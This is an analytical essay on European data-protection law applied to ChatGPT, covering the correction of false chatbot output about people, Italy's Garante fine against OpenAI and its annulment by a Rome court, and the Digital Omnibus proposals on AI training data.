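It is disputed whether a company can correct a chatbot's false statement about a person. A language model has no field for a birth date that a clerk could overwrite, as a database does. Its parameters determine how likely each next word is, so the same question can produce several different dates. On one view, a false answer is therefore not a stored record, and there is nothing to correct. Hamburg's data protection authority took a similar position in July 2024, arguing that language models do not store personal data, though it accepted that people have rights over the training data and the output. The European Data Protection Board's later opinion contradicts the claim that language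 models in general do not store personal data, but it still allows a company to show that its own model is anonymous.

noyb replied that the law covers information about people however a company produces it. If a system cannot give accurate information about individuals, a company should not use it for that purpose, and a disclaimer does not make up for the errors. The taskforce partly agreed. It observed that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as factually accurate, and wanted OpenAI to warn them that the text might be "biased or made up", in words quoted by Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. It did not think that a warning alone would satisfy the accuracy principle, and it refused to accept technical impossibility as an excuse.

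noyb seems right about the output. A statement that Holmen killed his sons is information about an identified man, whatever process generated it. But noyb's conclusion that such a system must not produce information about individuals goes further than the wording of the GDPR. Article 5 requires a company to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data, in light of the purposes for which it uses them. It does not require a product that never makes a mistake.

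The disagreement is therefore mostly about which steps are reasonable. The Garante had accepted erasure where correction was impossible, and the taskforce noted that OpenAI also steered people toward erasure. Blocking a name is a crude form of erasure, since it removes true information along with the false. Web search can help a chatbot give a better answer, but it leaves the underlying model unchanged. Both blocking and erasure usually depend on a complaint, so someone in Holmen's position has to discover the story first, possibly after an employer or neighbour has read it.

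## What became of Italy's case, and how did he report Europe's change of course?

When ChatGPT returned to Italy in April 2023, OpenAI still had to run an information campaign and give the Garante a plan for verifying users' ages. On 15 May, the deadline, OpenAI reported that it had bought space in La Repubblica and La Stampa, that it was preparing an educational video, and that La Repubblica had interviewed OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The order required the company to agree the campaign with the Garante beforehand, but OpenAI had not agreed any of these measures with the regulator. It then offered radio and television messages as well, but the Garante thought the plans fell below expectations and were unlikely to reach the intended public.

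Age verification went better. OpenAI hired Yoti to check the ages of users in Italy by scanning an identity document, charging a credit card a token amount, or analyzing a selfie. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which recounts these exchanges, OpenAI put the selfie method's error at 1.79 years.

### The notice of January 2024

On 26 January 2024 the Garante sent OpenAI a formal notice of alleged violations. It assessed the company's conduct as of 30 March 2023, the date of the block.

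The most important allegation was that OpenAI could not prove it had identified any legal basis for training on personal information before it started. The first draft of its risk assessment was dated 24 February 2023, and its written assessment of legitimate interest was undated. The Garante did not claim that legitimate interest could never justify such training. OpenAI had told the regulator that more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. It said it could not exclude personal information in advance, because the model needed it to learn how language works and to answer questions.

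OpenAI replied that the GDPR had not applied to it before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, since it had no office in the EU, offered no services there and did not monitor anyone there. It said it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected a major consumer product. After Europeans began using it, the company and its outside lawyers started work on the assessment on 11 January 2023. That explains why the assessment was late, but by OpenAI's own dates the first draft came twelve weeks after the launch.

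The Garante also objected that OpenAI had never notified it of the data breach of 20 March 2023, which potentially affected 440 people in Italy. OpenAI had notified Ireland's DPC within the GDPR's 72-hour limit and assumed that the DPC would pass the information on. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary the next day. The Garante did not accept that notifying the DPC was enough, since OpenAI had no lead authority at the time.

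On transparency, the Garante found that OpenAI's privacy policy was only in English and that people could not easily read it before entering their data to register. The policy covered users but not people whose data came from the web. OpenAI pointed to more than 170 blog posts, research papers and other publications since 2016. Those would have informed a machine-learning researcher, but hardly someone like Eva Lindner, the imaginary baker whose unpaid rent was mentioned on a town forum.

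OpenAI argued that neither the GDPR nor Italian law requires age verification, and that Article 8, on children's consent, applies only to companies that rely on consent. It seems to have won the second argument. Article 8 was in the January notice but not in a court's later list of the violations in the Garante's final decision.

### The fine

The Garante adopted that decision, no. 755, on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. It found violations on all the other points: the missing legal basis, the privacy policy, the breach notification and the age checks. It also found a violation because OpenAI had not carried out the 2023 campaign as ordered. The Garante ordered the company to pay €15 million and run a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, with content that the Garante would approve first.

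The list does not include the 2023 finding that ChatGPT produced false information about people. The Garante had sent Ireland the papers on violations it considered ongoing. Inaccuracy may have been among them, but the court did not name the violations.

No one had yet decided whether OpenAI could rely on legitimate interest to train on scraped text. The Garante fined it for failing to show that it had chosen a legal basis in time, which is easier to prove.

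### The Rome judgment

OpenAI asked the Tribunale di Roma, Rome's court of first instance, to annul the fine and the campaign, or at least to reduce the fine. Its ten grounds covered the Garante's jurisdiction, each violation, the size of the fine and the need for another campaign. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled the decision on jurisdiction alone.

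The outcome depended on the order of events. The DPC formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante's notice and more than eight months before the Garante's decision. From that date, OpenAI's lead authority was the DPC rather than the Garante.

The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before then. Failing to report a breach within 72 hours is a completed violation once the deadline passes, while a defective privacy policy is a continuing violation for as long as it stays online. The Garante said that the rules in force when a company committed a completed violation should determine who could act on it, and at that time every national authority could. It had handed the continuing violations to Ireland.

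Colla rejected this. The GDPR does not state what happens when a company acquires an EU establishment in the middle of a case, so she turned to Opinion 8/2019, which the EDPB had adopted in July 2019 at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. Under the opinion, if a company from outside the European Economic Area creates its main or only establishment in an EEA country during proceedings, any pending case passes to that country's authority, which continues it in cooperation with the others. Jurisdiction becomes permanent only once an authority makes a final decision. The Garante had not yet made one in February 2024, so she concluded that it should have transferred the case immediately.

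The Garante had read the opinion as limited to continuing violations, because one paragraph describes the questions at issue as "mainly" about those. Colla answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". The questions mainly concern continuing violations because a company is more likely to move during a long violation than a short one.

She also thought the Garante's distinction unworkable. A court would have to examine the substance of each violation, and decide whether it was complete, before it knew whether the regulator had any right to act. One case could also be divided between two countries, as this one had been. Invoking the rules in force at the time did not help, because the law had stayed the same. The facts had changed, since OpenAI now had an establishment in Ireland.

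An authority other than the lead may still handle a purely local matter, take urgent provisional measures, or act when the lead declines a case. Colla found that none of these exceptions applied. She noted that other national authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

The reasoning is most open to challenge where it relies on the EDPB's opinion, which is not binding. Colla called the opinion an authoritative guide to interpretation, yet she treated a breach of it, read together with the GDPR, as enough to make the decision unlawful. But the Garante was badly placed to object, because it belongs to the EDPB and had based its own defence on the same opinion. The larger problem is that a company can change its regulator halfway through an investigation by opening an office elsewhere. The EDPB accepted this in exchange for a clear cut-off date, which reduces the risk that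 two authorities claim the same case, or that none does.

The judgment released OpenAI's guarantee. It left each side to pay its own costs because the questions were new. Colla did not consider the other nine grounds, so she did not decide whether the training was lawful or the fine was fair.

She also did not annul the 2023 block, which OpenAI had not challenged in this case. She accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings as late as January 2024. OpenAI had incorporated the Irish company six days before the block, but the court counted from the DPC's recognition almost a year later.

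In Italy, the Garante could now only appeal to the Court of Cassation on points of law. The DPC was now responsible for handling the allegations, and an Italian court cannot order it to pursue them.

### The New York Times on a change of course

While OpenAI's case was awaiting its final hearing, the European Commission was preparing to rewrite parts of the law the Garante had applied. The New York Times described the plans in *Europe Begins Rethinking Its Crackdown on Big Tech*, shortly before the Commission published them on 19 November 2025. Neither the text republished by Deccan Herald nor the law firm Cooley's 2025 notice of the same title about the article names a writer. Satariano's authorship is unconfirmed, so the account below is attributed to the newspaper.

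The article's main claim was that the EU was "having second thoughts" after more than a decade of aggressive regulation. The newspaper had seen drafts of the package, which would make it easier to build AI using personal data, including sensitive data. The package would also narrow the definition of personal data and delay parts of the AI Act until at least 2027. The article gave mostly economic reasons for the change. Officials and business leaders worried that regulation was stifling growth and leaving European companies behind those of the United States and China. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had warned of an "existential" threat to the EU's prosperity. Criticism from the Trump administration added urgency, and Margrethe Vestager, who had led much of the earlier action against technology companies, had left the Commission.

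The sources were fairly balanced, and the newspaper disclosed their interests. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament who complained of a "jungle" of rules, had lobbied for Meta. Patrick Van Eecke, who saw a "mind-shift", worked for Cooley, which represents many technology companies. On the other side, Brando Benifei, who defended the AI Act, had helped draft it. Mathias Vermeulen, who co-founded the consultancy AWO, thought technology rules had become a scapegoat for Europe's economic troubles and that American and Chinese companies might gain most if the rules were relaxed.

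The drafts are good evidence that the Commission had changed direction, but the evidence that the GDPR was holding back growth is much weaker. Europe's small share of startup investment and its few large technology companies show that it is behind, but they don't show what caused this.

The headline was also broader than the Commission's proposals, which the newspaper itself called "relatively narrow." It noted that the Commission had left alone the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the two laws that American companies complained about most. Cases against Apple, X and Google had continued. In 2020 Satariano had reported that regulators barely enforced the GDPR against such companies, and the later article's description of Europe as a formidable watchdog was based largely on competition cases and rules about online content.

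### What the Digital Omnibus would change for AI training

The Commission's package, the Digital Omnibus, proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR. According to a Council of the EU paper, the article covers the use of personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest. A separate proposal would create an exception to the ban on using sensitive data.

Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Daten-Omnibus* that the clause would mainly make AI companies' existing, disputed reliance on legitimate interest more legally secure. Lindner thought it would probably change little, because the legal basis would still be Article 6 and companies would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests.

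The exception for sensitive data could matter much more. If the post mentions Lindner's depression, the exception could remove the obstacle that Article 9 poses, and her protection would then depend on the exception's safeguards.

Neither change would obviously have saved OpenAI from the Garante's main finding, because a company must still choose its legal basis before it starts processing personal data, even if the law confirms that legitimate interest is available.

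Supporters want legal certainty and lower costs. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting Article 88c. It also criticized the loss of another proposed article that would have authorized a body other than the EDPB to interpret what counts as personal data. It faulted an enforcement culture that resists any limit to that concept. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council presidency, promised lower compliance costs and more innovation.

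In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), Max Schrems warned that everything people had ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use". That overstates what the legitimate interest clause would allow if the balancing test survives. He has a better case about enforcement, which is slow and often depends on people knowing that a company has their data. Some lawyers doubt that the changes would simplify anything. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, Lokke Moerel of the law firm Morrison & Foerster argued that the Commission's original AI proposals would create more problems than they solved.

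### Where the proposal stands

The AI Act part of the package moved quickly and has been in force since July 2026. The GDPR part has not, because the Council, which represents the national governments, rejected much of it. An early draft dropped the new definition of personal data, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A second draft, of 15 April, also dropped Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as settled. The governments had become stricter than the privacy regulators. Agence Europe also reported that the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor had supported the clause in February, provided that it came with safeguards.

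Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that by July, industry found the wider deregulation drive too slow while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

That changed on 21 October 2026, when the Council, under Ireland's presidency, agreed a negotiating position that allows AI training on the basis of legitimate interest, with a right to object. It also allows the use of sensitive data in training, subject to safeguards. The definition of personal data stays the same, but the EDPB would give guidance on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers so that the data no longer point directly to a person. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects first. noyb called the result "digital expropriation".

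None of this is law yet. The Parliament has to adopt its own position before the two institutions and the Commission can negotiate a final text. Rudl expected that position in February 2027, but it may come later. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October, and noyb's *Ranking* of members drew on more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions. The talks there paused in December because of divisions within the European People's Party, the largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation that is lobbying for its own changes.
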